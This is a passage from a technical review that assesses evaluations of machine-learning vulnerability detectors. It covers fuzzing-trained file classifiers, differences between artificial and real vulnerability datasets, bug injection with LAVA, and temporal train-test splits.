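Mutation produces more files but not more flaws. Removing duplicates with AFL's own method would not solve this. *FuzzerAid* (2022), which presents a tool for grouping crashes by cause, reports a comparison in which AFL's method split the crashes from a single bug into 109 groups.

Each library therefore provides only three flaws for estimating how often the classifier would catch a new one. Suppose it caught all three LibXML2 flaws, where catching a flaw means detecting essentially all its variants. A classifier that catches half of all new flaws would catch all three with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%, and one that catches 37% would do so about one time in twenty. These calculations treat the three flaws as a random sample of future ones, which is generous because they are flaws for which someone had published a PoC.

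The effective sample could be even smaller, because a fuzzer can easily produce far more variants from one PoC than from another, and Copty and colleagues do not report how many came from each. The LibTIFF classifier missed 6.6% of the malicious files. These may have been spread evenly across the three flaws, or they may have been every variant of one flaw that produced few files. In the second case, the classifier would have caught only two of the three flaws, and its recall would still be 93.4%. Copty and colleagues also do not report whether the classifiers flagged the six original PoC files.

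Mutated copies test whether small edits to a known exploit can get it past the filter. Such edits can defeat filters that match exact signatures, and an attacker may well try them. But the LibXML2 counts suggest that many of the edits were inconsequential. *ContraFix* (2026), a system that mutates PoCs to help repair vulnerabilities, warns that blind changes to a file's bytes typically produce files that the program rejects before it reaches the flaw, but in the IBM test, malicious files outnumbered rejected ones by about three to one. One likely reason is that much of each PoC has no bearing on the flaw, so AFL could alter it without stopping the crash.

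### Malformed files and malicious files

Merging rejected and malicious files is reasonable for a filter, but it makes the two LibXML2 recall figures hard to compare. In the generated data, rejected files far outnumbered crashing ones, so the 84.0% mostly measures how well the classifier recognised malformed XML. In the exploit test, roughly three quarters of the merged class were malicious, assuming the group discarded files at random. The rise to 99.99% could reflect this change in the kind of file as much as any ability to anticipate new flaws.

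The classifier may even have caught the exploits because they were malformed. Jurczyk describes the file for CVE-2016-1838 as malformed. According to the crash record, the parser hit a fatal error at a closing tag and, while preparing an error message with some of the surrounding text, read one byte before the start of a block of memory. A classifier that had learned only to recognise broken XML could well have flagged this file.

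The reason a dangerous file was blocked hardly matters to an operator, but it is very important to the claim that the classifier can detect new flaws. A classifier that recognises only broken XML would miss a well-formed file that triggers a flaw. Copty and colleagues do not report separate recall figures for rejected and malicious files, so their results cannot show whether the classifier recognises more than broken XML.

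LibTIFF gives clearer evidence on this point because its exploit test contained no rejected files. Every file that counted towards the 93.4% recall had crashed the library or failed a sanitizer check. The classifier could still have relied on some general oddity in those files.

### Where the harmless files came from

The harmless starting files came from Wikipedia and FileFormat.info, while the malicious ones came from security researchers. As with the V8 classifier, a difference in origin can make a test too easy. The IBM classifiers could not have learned this difference, because neither source was in their training data. But the two groups of files may still have differed in many ways unrelated to the flaw.

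Harder harmless examples would closely resemble the exploit. *DeepDiff* (2026), a system for checking that a security fix has not broken anything else, generates some of its harmless inputs close to the input that triggers the flaw. It runs each one on the vulnerable program, discards those that crash and records whether the rest reach the code that the fix changed. *ContraFix* similarly treats a variant that looks safe as useful only if it passes through the same part of the program as the crashing one, since otherwise it may be safe only because the parser stopped early.

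Some files of this kind may have ended up in the IBM test set, because AFL also mutated the PoCs and labeled any variant that the library processed normally as benign. Copty and colleagues do not say how many. If they were common, they might explain some of the LibXML2 false alarms.

Another possible cause is the change of release. The classifier learned which files cause trouble for LibXML2 2.6.32, but the test labels came from version 2.9.3. A file that crashes the old release but not the new one would count as a false alarm, even though the prediction was right for the old release.

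AFL also made both the training files and the test variants. If the classifiers had learned to recognise AFL's style of mutation, the exploit test would not fully reveal it. The design reduces this risk somewhat because AFL mutated the harmless test files too, so signs of mutation alone would not separate the classes. But this also means that the false-positive rates are for mutated Wikipedia and TIFF files, and the experiment gives no rate for unedited documents.

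### A flaw that the old LibTIFF probably did not have

CVE-2017-10688 is a flaw in the LibTIFF code that writes a TIFF file's directory, the list of its properties. Debian's *CVE-2017-10688* lists an older package, based on version 3 of the library, as unaffected, with the note "vulnerable code not present". LibTIFF's *Changes in TIFF v4.0.0* describes considerable changes to the source file that contains this code, mostly a clean rewrite to support a larger version of the format. The flaw was therefore probably absent from the 2004 release on which the classifier was trained. A fuzzing run on tiffdump would also have been unlikely to exercise this code in any release, because tiffdump reads TIFF files but does not write them.

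The results are not broken down by CVE, so it is unclear whether the classifier caught this flaw's variants. If it did, its training data included no example of the flaw and probably no run of the faulty code. That might be a more impressive kind of generalisation than detecting another way to trigger an old mistake. It might also mean that the classifier was responding to some general irregularity in the files, since it had no way to learn what makes this flaw occur.

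The LibTIFF figures are also inconsistent. The text describes about 10,000 files in each class, but the confusion matrix contains 112,048 harmless and 141,037 malicious files. The group had cut the classes to equal size but the matrix is 56% malicious, so a stray digit would not explain the difference. The 94.3% F1 score for this test matches the F1 on malicious files alone, while the other three published F1 scores match the average of the two classes. The error rates may still be correct, but they evidently come from a different set of files than the one described in the text.

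### What the group achieved, and what came next

Few learned detectors of the period were tested this way. Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju (2026), in *Zero Day Attacks*, reviewed 20 years of documented attacks that exploited flaws before their disclosure. They also examined learned intrusion detectors meant to catch such attacks, and found that many look for unusual behaviour instead of the exploitation of an unknown flaw. One of the most detailed studies they discuss used simulated attacks, whereas Copty and colleagues used real flaws that became public long after the training release. Copty and colleagues also included confusion matrices and ROC curves, which let readers find the problems that the headline accuracy doesn't show.

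Memory corruption was the most common cause in the attacks that Jibunoh and colleagues reviewed, so a filter trained on crashes and sanitizer reports at least targets an important class of flaw. However, the flaws in the exploit test were not necessarily severe. Ubuntu lists CVE-2016-1838 as denial of service, and Debian lists CVE-2017-10688 the same way, meaning that an attacker could make the program fail. The sanitizer report for CVE-2016-1838 is also the same kind of evidence that AFL used to label the training files. For at least these two flaws, the test covered later discoveries but not a more harmful kind of attack.

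The LibTIFF result is much more encouraging than the LibXML2 result, which is weakened by false alarms. The LibTIFF classifier ranked mutated exploits well above most harmless files, with an AUC of 96%, and the test contained no rejected files to inflate recall. This suggests that fuzzing an old release can help a classifier recognize files that will break a much later release. However, the test covered only three flaws and the results are not broken down by flaw, so they can't be used to estimate how often this would happen.

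The group planned to extend the method to connected devices such as pacemakers and to programs written in JavaScript. The work was part of SMESEC, an EU project on security for small and medium-sized businesses, and project slides in Cyberwatching.eu's *Cybersecurity for small and medium enterprises* (2020) still list IBM's virtual patch among its components. But the project's entry in CORDIS, the EU's research database, *Protecting Small and Medium-sized Enterprises digital technology through an innovative cyber-SECurity framework*, lists only one paper on the method, the original, which the group presented at a workshop in Crete in September 2018. Murik and Copty's patent application, *ADVERSIAL DEEP NEURAL NETWORK FUZZING*, describes training a similar classifier on labeled inputs but using it to search for vulnerabilities, not to block files.

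## How much do results change between artificial and real vulnerabilities?

The IBM classifiers were trained on files that triggered real mistakes, but many function-level detectors are trained on flaws written on purpose, and developers often test them on similar flaws. If such a detector then fails on real code, it may have learned little about real flaws from the artificial training data, or the artificial test may have been too easy to show how little it had learned.

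In a comparison first posted in December 2025 and since revised, Lu and Lagaisse at KU Leuven trained four detectors separately on each of four datasets and tested every resulting model on all four datasets. Two of the detectors, Devign and ReVeal, read a function as a graph, while LineVul and VulBERTa read it as a sequence of tokens. The Juliet dataset is artificial, and the other three, Devign (which shares its name with the detector), BigVul and ICVul, come from real software. ICVul is a smaller collection that, like BigVul, takes its vulnerable functions from security fixes, but it filters out suspicious ones. Lu and Lagaisse removed duplicate functions and kept one fixed test set per dataset.

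The table gives LineVul's F1 in percent.

| Tested on | Trained on Juliet | Trained on Devign | Trained on BigVul | Trained on ICVul | Flagging every function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet | 94.5 | 53.1 | 0 | 31.3 | 54.0 |
| Devign | 54.0 | 60.1 | 1.9 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| BigVul | 10.7 | 9.3 | 91.0 | 11.8 | 10.6 |
| ICVul | 51.2 | 55.9 | 13.1 | 51.7 | 56.0 |

The last column is calculated from published results. A trivial detector that flags every function has 100% recall and precision equal to the base rate b, so its F1 is 2b / (1 + b). The published accuracy, precision and recall imply base rates of 37.0% for the Juliet test set, 45.5% for Devign, 5.6% for BigVul and 38.9% for ICVul.

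After training on Juliet, LineVul scores 94.5% on held-out Juliet functions, 54.0% on Devign, 10.7% on BigVul and 51.2% on ICVul. The BigVul score is low mostly because so few of its functions are vulnerable, and the trivial detector scores almost the same there.

On all three real datasets, a function flagged by the Juliet-trained model was about as likely to be vulnerable as one picked at random. The model's precision was 45.8% on Devign, where 45.5% of the test functions were vulnerable. The two figures were 5.8% and 5.6% for BigVul, and 38.8% and 38.9% for ICVul. ReVeal trained on Juliet had an F1 of 72.9% on Juliet, 57.0% on Devign, 9.9% on BigVul and 54.9% on ICVul. Its precision on the real datasets was also close to the share of functions that were vulnerable.

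### Real training data often did no better

The rest of the table makes it harder to blame Juliet for this, because training on real code doesn't guarantee that a detector will work on other real code. LineVul trained on BigVul scores 91.0% on BigVul and almost nothing elsewhere, because it flags very few functions in the other datasets. Even on ICVul, which also comes from security fixes, it reaches only 13.1%.

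LineVul scores 51.7% on ICVul's test functions when trained on ICVul itself, half a point more than when trained on Juliet, and its precision of 39.0% is again no better than chance. It apparently learned nothing useful about these functions from either dataset. The fall from 94.5% to 51.2% therefore can't all be due to artificial training data, since training on real data from the same source would not have prevented it.

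LineVul does learn something when trained and tested on Devign, where 65.7% of the functions it flags are vulnerable, well above the 45.5% base rate. Its F1 is still slightly below the trivial detector's, but only because it misses almost half of the vulnerable functions.

Lu and Lagaisse do not attribute the falling scores to any single cause, because the datasets differ in too many ways. Juliet has 253,002 functions and ICVul has 15,396. Devign's functions come from only two projects. The vulnerable share varies from 6% to 46%, and each dataset has its own labeling method. The five most common types of weakness in ICVul do not appear in Juliet, so a detector trained on Juliet saw no examples of them. Some detectors also can't process every function, and the Devign and VulBERTa pipelines discarded part of BigVul before training. Isolating the effect of artificial code would require keeping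 the weakness types, vulnerable share, labeling method and dataset size fixed and changing only whether the flaws are artificial or real.

Lu and Lagaisse also examined the numerical features that two of the detectors start from, before any training on vulnerabilities. In Juliet, the features of vulnerable and harmless functions overlapped heavily, much as they did in ICVul. This suggests that Juliet's flaws don't stand out from the start, and that Juliet is easy for LineVul because it learned some regularity during training that worked only within Juliet. The evidence is weak, because they compared the features on a two-dimensional projection that distorts distances.

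### The first warnings

In 2020, Chakraborty and colleagues took detectors with published F1 scores of up to 85% and tested them on real code. They used the FFmpeg and QEMU functions from the Devign dataset, plus a new dataset of 18,169 functions, 9% of them vulnerable, from the Chromium browser and Debian's Linux kernel. F1 fell from the published scores by an average of 73% without retraining, and by an average of 54% after retraining on the real datasets.

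VulDeePecker's developers trained it on a mixture of test programs and code from known vulnerabilities, and reported an F1 of 85.4%. It scored 12.2% on the Chromium and Debian functions, and when Chakraborty and colleagues retrained it on real code, this rose only to 15.7%. Retraining helped more on FFmpeg and QEMU, where the score rose from 14.3% to 35.2%. Unsuitable training data was evidently part of the problem, but most of the gap remained after retraining.

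The comparison for Juliet is less reliable. A model that had scored 84.0% on Juliet scored 11.2% on Chromium and Debian and 37.7% on FFmpeg and QEMU. However, the reported accuracy on Chromium and Debian is 38%, which fits the stated precision and recall only if about 60% of the test functions were vulnerable, compared with 9% in the dataset. Given the other results, the score probably does drop on real code, but the exact size of the drop is doubtful.

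The published scores were also an unreliable baseline. The Devign paper reported an F1 of 73.3%, but the detector's code was not released, so Chakraborty and colleagues had to reimplement it. Their best version scored 57.2% on the publicly available part of the same data. Differences like this, which are unrelated to the kind of vulnerability, may account for some of the average fall.

Many detectors replace the names of variables and functions with generic labels such as VAR1 and FUNC1, so that unusual names don't affect the model. Artificial test programs tend to follow templates, so many of them become identical once the names are gone. After one detector's preprocessing, 69% of the samples in the artificial Juliet dataset were duplicates, compared with 9% in the Chromium and Debian data and 21% in the FFmpeg and QEMU data. A random split of Juliet would then put copies of many training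 samples in the test set, even if every original program was different.

Chakraborty and colleagues also built their own detector, ReVeal, which uses a graph of the code and rebalances the training data. It reached an F1 of 41.3% on Chromium and Debian, where flagging everything as vulnerable would give about 17%. On FFmpeg and QEMU it reached 64.4%, only about two points more than flagging everything. Better methods helped on real code, but the scores stayed far below those that first drew attention to the field.

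### Whole codebases instead of selected functions

Even when every flaw in a dataset is real, the dataset can differ from a real project because researchers choose which harmless functions to include. Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this difference in *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets*. The University of Waterloo group, led by a different Chakraborty, built the Real-Vul dataset from the full source code of ten projects, including Chromium, Linux and FFmpeg. Its test set has 1,110 vulnerable functions and 913,249 others, so 0.12% are known to be vulnerable. The group calls the others "uncertain" because some may contain unreported flaws.

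LineVul had an F1 of 90% on BigVul, the dataset its developers had used, but 2% on Real-Vul. F1 fell partly because LineVul's false-positive rate rose from roughly 0.2% to 11%, and partly because vulnerable functions were about fifty times rarer in Real-Vul. Recall rose slightly, from 84% to 90%. If vulnerable functions had been as common as in BigVul, the error rates LineVul had on Real-Vul would have given an F1 of about 50%. On Real-Vul, LineVul raised 114,629 false alarms, more than a hundred for each flaw it caught.

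LineVul's published recall of 90% and false-positive rate of 11% imply an AUC of at least 80%, but its published AUC is 58%. If the error rates are right, LineVul could still rank functions fairly well and failed mainly because flaws are so rare, but if the AUC is right, it could hardly rank them at all.

The headline drop in F1 for another detector, DeepWukong, from 93% to 2%, also needs care because the two scores belong to different models. The 93% is for a model trained and tested on SARD, the collection of artificial test programs, and the 2% is for a model that the group had retrained on BigVul.

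The Waterloo group also ran the comparison in the other direction. It trained DeepWukong on Real-Vul with equal numbers of vulnerable and other samples, then tested that model on both kinds of data. On SARD, the model had a recall of 89% and a false-positive rate of about 13%. On Real-Vul, it had a recall of 53% and a false-positive rate of about 11%. This is much cleaner evidence, because the training data was the same in both tests and neither rate depends on how common the flaws are. The artificial flaws were easier to find, even for a model trained on real ones. A developer who tested only on SARD would have expected the detector to miss about one flaw in nine, but it missed nearly half of those in Real-Vul.

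### A large gap between two real datasets

In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) found an even larger difference between two datasets of real code. They merged four public collections, including BigVul, removed duplicates, applied stricter labeling rules and split the result by date. The new dataset, PrimeVul, has 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 harmless ones from 755 projects.

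StarCoder2, a language model for code with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 of 68.3% when fine-tuned and tested on BigVul. The same fine-tuned model had an F1 of 3.1% on PrimeVul, and training on PrimeVul instead raised this only to 18.1%. Flagging every function in the PrimeVul test set as vulnerable would give an F1 of about 5%.

Since the base rate differs between the two datasets, recall at a fixed false-positive rate is a fairer comparison. With the cut-off set to flag at most 0.5% of harmless functions, a rate Ding and colleagues considered tolerable for developers, StarCoder2 caught 31% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul but only 3% of those in PrimeVul. After training on PrimeVul it caught 10%, which was better than the 0.5% expected from guessing but still left most of the vulnerable functions undetected.

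The score on BigVul was high partly because about 13% of the vulnerable functions in its test set also appeared in its training set, identical except for spacing. PrimeVul had no such copies. The rest of the gap between the two scores probably comes from the labels and the split by date, but the experiment changed these together, so their effects can't be separated. Giving more weight to mistakes on vulnerable functions during training raised another model's F1 slightly but left its miss rate near 90%, so the scarcity of vulnerable training examples was probably not the main obstacle.

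Ding and colleagues also tested detectors on pairs of functions, one from before a security fix and one from after it, that shared at least 80% of their text. StarCoder2, trained on PrimeVul, labeled both functions correctly in 2.3% of the pairs and called both harmless in 88.3%. OpenAI's GPT-4 did no better than guessing on such pairs, even when told to reason step by step, though this 2024 result is poor evidence about current models. A detector that mostly recognises the kind of code that tends to contain flaws will fail this test, because both functions in a pair are the same kind of code.

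StarCoder2's score fell from 68.3% to 3.1% with no artificial vulnerabilities involved, a drop about as large as those from artificial to real data. These results suggest that a detector's high score on a dataset labelled "real" may not carry over to other real data.

### When a detector's own test set is no guide

Li and colleagues tested whether developers can use a model's scores on its own dataset to choose between training sets, even if those scores are too optimistic. They used BenchVul, their manually checked test set. For each of 25 dangerous types of weakness, it contains 50 vulnerable functions and their fixed versions, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. They trained UniXcoder, a small language model for code, on eight datasets in turn. After each round, they measured its accuracy on held-out data from the same dataset and on BenchVul, which shared no functions with any of the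 training sets.

| Training set | Accuracy on its own held-out data | Accuracy on BenchVul |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 77.6% | 51.9% |
| CVEfixes | 71.3% | 60.7% |
| SafeCoder | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| CleanVul | 66.5% | 69.5% |
| VulnPatchPairs | 59.5% | 52.3% |
| DiverseVul | 58.8% | 61.9% |
| TitanVul | 58.4% | 76.7% |
| PrimeVul | 54.9% | 64% |

BigVul has the highest score on its own held-out data and the lowest on BenchVul, so a developer who picked the training set with the best held-out score would have ended up with a detector barely better than chance. TitanVul and VulnPatchPairs are about a point apart on their own data but 24 points apart on BenchVul. Across the eight datasets, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few points.

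TitanVul, the training set built by Li and colleagues, has 38,863 vulnerable functions with their fixes, drawn from seven public datasets. The group cleaned it with three language-model agents. The first judged whether a code change really fixed a vulnerability, the second looked for mistakes in that judgement, and the third weighed the two and gave a score. The group also trained UniXcoder on all the public data with duplicates removed but without this filtering. That set was larger but had worse labels, and accuracy on BenchVul was 64.7%, lower than with TitanVul.

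Some of TitanVul's lead may come from its similarity to BenchVul. Li and colleagues built both datasets from the same public sources, used language models to filter both, and preferred flaws that a reader can understand from one function alone. Other training sets did not have this advantage. BenchVul may also be easier than ordinary code for the same reason, which would explain how a model can score 18 points higher there than on TitanVul's held-out data. The lead did not extend to every model. CodeBERT, an older language model, had an accuracy of 50.4% on BenchVul after training on TitanVul.

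Differences between programming languages do not explain the pattern. On the 230 pairs of C and C++ functions in BenchVul, UniXcoder reached 73.0% after training on TitanVul, 70.6% after PrimeVul and 55.2% after BigVul, which also consists of C and C++ code.

### Injected bugs

Juliet's flaws are in small programs written to contain them. Bug injection instead adds artificial flaws to full-sized programs, which should make the examples more realistic while keeping the labels exact.

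LAVA, a tool introduced in 2016, adds bugs to programs automatically. It runs a program on a sample input and tracks where the program uses each byte. It looks for bytes that have little effect on the program's behaviour, such as the contents of an ignored field, and for points on the executed path where the program still has those bytes in memory. LAVA adds a memory error at one of these points that occurs only when the bytes hold a particular value. Finally, it runs the modified program to check that an input with that value triggers the error and that ordinary inputs do not. Every bug therefore has a known location and a triggering input, which researchers rarely have for large numbers of natural bugs.

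*Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2021) ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs with injected bugs to find out whether such bugs are a fair substitute for real ones. Four of the programs came from LAVA-M, a widely used benchmark made with the original version of LAVA, and 16 came from Rode0day, a bug-finding competition that mostly used newer versions. The fuzzers included AFL, AFL++, Honggfuzz and QSYM, which combines mutation with a solver that finds inputs that satisfy conditions in the code. Runs lasted from 1 to 28 days, and the study used 733,000 hours of processor time.

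The fuzzers triggered 3,421 different injected bugs but found none of the publicly reported natural bugs in three of the programs. Those programs, the database SQLite, the network tool tcpdump and the file identification tool `file`, contained at least 50 such bugs.

The count of zero makes natural bugs look harder to find than they are. Most of the 50 could be detected only with AddressSanitizer, which Bundt and colleagues had not compiled in because LAVA's bugs crash the program without it. The tcpdump bugs for which they had triggering inputs also needed command-line options that the experiment didn't use, so no input file could have reached them. In a later, separate experiment, improved versions of AFL++ and Honggfuzz occasionally found three of the four natural bugs in the `file` utility, though never more than one in a 24-hour run.

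The location of the bugs is better evidence because it does not depend on the sanitizer. Bundt and colleagues defined a program's "main path" as the branches that fuzzers typically reached within an hour. In the three programs, 172 of the 204 injected bugs were at most one branch away from this path, because LAVA can only place bugs on a path it has already seen the program take. In SQLite, by contrast, the PoCs for the natural bugs ran 10,454 small blocks of code, and the fuzzers never reached 34% of those blocks. In file, the fuzzers missed only 13 of 1,831 blocks, but the two natural bugs that needed no sanitizer were at least two functions away from the main path.

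Part of the difference comes from the age of the programs. OSS-Fuzz had already fuzzed the file utility for years, and developers had fixed the bugs it found. The remaining natural bugs had survived that fuzzing, while the injected bugs were new. Injected bugs might therefore be a reasonable model of mistakes in new code but a poor model of those in a mature library.

### Easier to trigger than they look

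The original LAVA bugs compare four bytes of the input with a fixed number. A fuzzer that guesses at random has about one chance in four billion of matching it, but the number can be extracted from the compiled program. When Bundt and colleagues extracted the program's constants and gave them to AFL as a dictionary, it found 655 of 861 bugs in the one-day experiments, compared with 15 without the dictionary.

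Later versions of LAVA tried to close this gap. One passes the input bytes from function to function instead of keeping them in one global list, so that the data flow looks more natural. Another, which Bundt and colleagues added, makes the error depend on a formula with three input values and a fixed number, so that looking up the number should no longer be enough to trigger the error. But several fuzzers set two of the three values to 0 or 1, which reduced the formula to a simple comparison again.

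The newer bugs took longer to find. The typical discovery time was about one minute for the easier LAVA-M programs, four minutes for the easier Rode0day programs and three hours for the harder ones. Three hours is still short compared with the days or weeks that most fuzzing jobs run.

This study tested fuzzers, but the dictionary result also applies to learned detectors. AFL improved enormously by using a peculiarity of the injection tool, which would help far less on natural bugs because they seldom depend on one fixed number in one place. A detector trained on injected bugs could take a similar shortcut. An input classifier might learn which numbers LAVA chose, and a function-level detector might learn to recognize the code LAVA adds.

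### Artificial data for training, real data for scoring

Artificial flaws can still be useful in training. Several groups have trained detectors with them and tested on real flaws, with good results.

VulChecker, a 2023 detector, was trained on artificial samples that its developers had combined with code from real projects. It identified 24 CVEs in 19 real projects. The Juliet-trained version of LineVul also learned from artificial samples, but only as small separate programs. The real code surrounding VulChecker's training flaws may explain the difference in results, but the detectors also represent programs differently, so the comparison isn't controlled. Calculating VulChecker's recall would also require the number of CVEs it missed.

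VGX (2024) generates training samples by editing real, harmless functions to make them vulnerable. With some of these samples added to its training data, an existing detector found 13 CVEs it had missed before. This is stronger evidence about the artificial data, because only the detector's training set changed.

Extra training samples can be useful without containing new flaws. Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues noticed that LineVul relied heavily on particular tokens, so they made copies of the vulnerable functions in Real-Vul and inserted code that doesn't change what the program does. Compared with training on equal numbers of vulnerable and other functions, this raised LineVul's F1 on the real test set from 20% to 46%. Precision rose from 11% to 37%, while recall fell from 99% to 65%. The graph-based detectors gained much less, perhaps because the inserted code left the important connections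 in their graphs unchanged.

Li and colleagues also improved accuracy by adding agent-written samples to TitanVul. On hard-coded credentials, such as passwords written into source code, accuracy rose from 60% to 83%. However, the seven public datasets together contained only 21 examples of this weakness, and BenchVul has 50, so the same system of agents must have written at least 29 of the vulnerable test functions. The whole improvement on this weakness could therefore come from learning the agents' style, which is why the scoring data has to be real.

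Artificial flaws help with scoring because the tester knows about all of them and can count those a tool misses. They can also isolate a particular skill. For example, the trigger for one bug injected into tcpdump was a formula with three input values. Angora, a fuzzer that tracks how input bytes affect the program's conditions, found the bug in a median of about 100 seconds. AFL found it only in the week-long runs, after a median of three days.

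## How should training and test data be separated in time?

The IBM group left at least seven years between its training releases and the exploits in its test, so an error of a few months in a date made no difference. Function-level detectors need far more labeled examples, which researchers usually take from a continuous run of years and split at a single date. The result then depends on which date they assign to each flaw.

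### One flaw, several dates

Here is an invented history of a flaw in a library.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2014 | A developer writes the faulty function |
| June 2014 | Release 1 ships with it, and releases 2 and 3 follow in June 2015 and June 2016 with the function unchanged |
| November 2016 | A developer commits the fix |
| January 2017 | The CVE entry appears |
| February 2017 | Release 4 ships with the fix |

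By the last day of 2016, the faulty function had been available for almost three years, but a team training a detector that day would have had no reason to label it vulnerable. A fixed version had existed for a few weeks, though outsiders had not been told that it closed a security hole. The published designs treat such flaws differently.

| Design | Where the flaw goes | Later knowledge in the training data |
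|---|---|---|
| Random split | Chance places the faulty and fixed functions | The January 2017 label, and possibly the fix itself while the faulty function is in the test |
| Next-release split, trained on release 2 and tested on release 3 | The faulty function is in both sets | The January 2017 label, unless researchers use only the labels known at the time |
| Commit-date split at the end of 2016 | Both versions go into training, dated November 2016 | That the November change fixed a vulnerability |
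| Calendar split at the end of 2016, with labels as known then | Both versions go into the test for 2017 | None from the CVE labels |

### Random splits and commit dates

Ding and colleagues call the problem with random splits "time travel". A model can train on the fixed version of a function and then be tested on the older, faulty version. This does not always raise its score, since a model that relied on resemblance would label the faulty version safe too. Random splits also give the model a more general advantage, because it trains on the kinds of mistake that people reported in later years. Cross-validation, which uses each part of the data in turn as the test set, has the same problem if the parts are chosen at random.

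For PrimeVul, Ding and colleagues sorted the samples by commit date and used the oldest 80% for training, the next 10% for validation and the newest 10% for testing. This keeps fixes from the test years out of training. The training labels can still reflect later knowledge, because they come from vulnerability databases compiled afterwards. In the example, the model would learn in 2016 that the November commit was a security fix, two months before the public did. The delay can be longer, because some organisations fix vulnerabilities without announcing them, as *Data Preparation for Software Vulnerability Prediction* (2021), a review of the field, points out.

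The commit date of a fix also doesn't show how old the code is. FFmpeg's flaw from 2003 would count as 2026 data because developers fixed it in 2026. A commit-date split therefore tests a detector on flaws discovered later, many of them in old code. A team that wants to check newly written code would need a different test.

### Vulnerable code that still counts as safe

CVE entries and security fixes supply labels only for vulnerable code. All other code is labeled "safe" by default, although nobody has confirmed that it is free of flaws.

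A dataset assembled today includes many vulnerabilities in old code that were discovered years after it was written. A team training a detector in 2016 would not have had the later discoveries as examples of vulnerable code. Some of the affected functions would have been in its training set labeled safe, so the model would have learned to classify them as safe. Most of the fixed versions that now serve as harmless examples did not yet exist.

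The delay is long even for software under constant testing. Kato, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *Raise or Check?*, cite a median of 324 days between a bug's introduction and its fix in OSS-Fuzz projects, although developers typically fixed a bug within two days of its detection. About half of the bugs that OSS-Fuzz eventually finds would therefore still count as safe code 324 days after their introduction.

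Jimenez, Rwemalika and Papadakis (2019), in *The Importance of Accounting for Real-World Labelling When Predicting Software Vulnerabilities*, measured how the timing of labels affects a detector. Their models were random forests, which combine many decision trees. The models used code metrics and the names of functions and imports to predict which files in the Linux kernel, OpenSSL and Wireshark were vulnerable. In one experiment, all labels were those known at the time of the study. In the other, the models trained on one or three earlier releases, with only the vulnerabilities reported by then, and were tested on the next release.

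Changing the labels matters because most files carry over from one release to the next. Today's labels mark the faulty function in the example as vulnerable in both release 2 and release 3, so a model can classify it correctly in the test by memorizing it from training. If we use the labels of the time instead, the function is safe in training and vulnerable in the test, and memorizing it leads to the wrong answer.

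The models did much worse without the later labels. *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog* (Paramitha, Feng and Massacci, 2025) reports differences of 73.5% and 43.5% for Linux and 37.0% and 8.7% for OpenSSL. In each pair, one figure is for precision and the other for recall, but the paper's table and text are inconsistent about which is which. Wrong labels may not explain the whole loss. Paramitha and colleagues point out that most of a release's vulnerabilities are reported after it ships, so a training set with only the labels available at the time can contain very few vulnerable files.

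### A new training set for each year

Paramitha and colleagues objected to Jimenez and colleagues' release-based design for two reasons. Releases are unevenly spaced in time, and some projects publish several on the same day, so a model can learn nothing new between them. Jimenez and colleagues also kept today's labels for the test files, which no developer would have had at the time.

Their own design splits the data by calendar year. For each year-end T, they collected the functions whose CVE entries had appeared by then, using 80% for training and 10% for validation. They then tested each model twice. The retrospective test used the remaining 10% and gives roughly the result a research paper would have reported at that date. The perspective test used functions whose CVE entries appeared during the following 12 months, as a user of the model would have encountered them.

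They applied this to four datasets: the Linux kernel, OpenSSL and Poppler portions of BigVul, and the real vulnerabilities from VulDeePecker's data. The five models were VulDeePecker, Code2Vec, CodeBERT, LineVul and ReGVD, which range from small networks to pre-trained language models for code.

CodeBERT, LineVul and ReGVD had significantly lower recall on the perspective test than on the retrospective one. For these models, a randomly chosen retrospective result was better than a randomly chosen perspective one 70% to 75% of the time. Precision did not differ significantly for any model. The gap depended heavily on the data. LineVul's precision and recall both fell by more than a third on VulDeePecker's dataset, but each changed by less than 2% on Linux.

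Paramitha and colleagues also asked whether the models improved from year to year as training data accumulated. They used the Mann-Kendall test, which compares every pair of years:

S = Σ sign(later score − earlier score)

Each pair of scores adds 1 to S if the score rose, −1 if it fell and 0 if it stayed the same. Scores of 50%, 60%, 55% and 70% give five rises and one fall, so S = 4. The test then calculates the probability that a random ordering of the scores would give a value at least this far from zero. With four datasets per model, that probability had to be below 1.25%.

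Only one of the 40 series, VulDeePecker's recall on its own dataset, rose significantly. Paramitha and colleagues concluded that most of the models were not learning. They contrasted this with experiments on DiverseVul, another dataset of real functions, where F1 rose from 0.38 to 0.46 as the training share grew from 10% to 90%. Those shares were random samples with complete labels, so they did not follow the order in which vulnerabilities became known.

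The evidence for "not learning" is weaker than the count of one in 40 suggests. Poppler had at most five test years, one of them with a single function. Five scores in random order rise or fall without a break in 2 of 120 cases, or 1.7%, so even an unbroken rise on Poppler could not have met the 1.25% threshold. OpenSSL had six test years, and only an unbroken rise or fall would have met the threshold. CodeBERT's precision on Linux, with eight test years, narrowly missed it. The test set also changed every year, so harder flaws in later years could have hidden an improvement. The results do show that more data brought no dependable gain, so waiting for more CVEs is not a reliable way to fix a weak detector.

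The datasets had no dates for the code itself, so Paramitha and colleagues dated both the faulty and fixed functions by the CVE entry. When training on data from before that date, they left out the faulty function, which a real team would have included as safe code. Their main experiment therefore measures the effect of missing knowledge but not of wrong labels in training.

### Which labels the test should use

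In an additional experiment, Paramitha and colleagues added functions whose flaws had not yet been disclosed to the retrospective test and labeled them harmless, as everyone would have believed at the time. Precision dropped for most models and datasets because the models flagged most of these functions, which counted as false alarms even though the flags were correct under later labels.

Paramitha and colleagues prefer to test with the labels known at the time, because those determine how accurate a detector seems to its users. Their example is a vulnerability disclosed in 2021 in a version of the Java logging library log4j that had reached the end of its support in 2015. A model that flagged the faulty code in 2015 would have seemed wrong for years, and developers might well have stopped using it.

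Users are likely to be disappointed for that reason, but it doesn't justify scoring the detector against the labels available at the time. The tool is meant to find flaws that nobody has reported, and those labels would count each such success as an error. Jimenez and colleagues take training labels from the training date and test labels from as late as possible, which seems better for measuring detection. The newest test years are still at a disadvantage because people have had less time to find their flaws, so more of the apparent false alarms will be correct.

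### Keeping the parts of one flaw together

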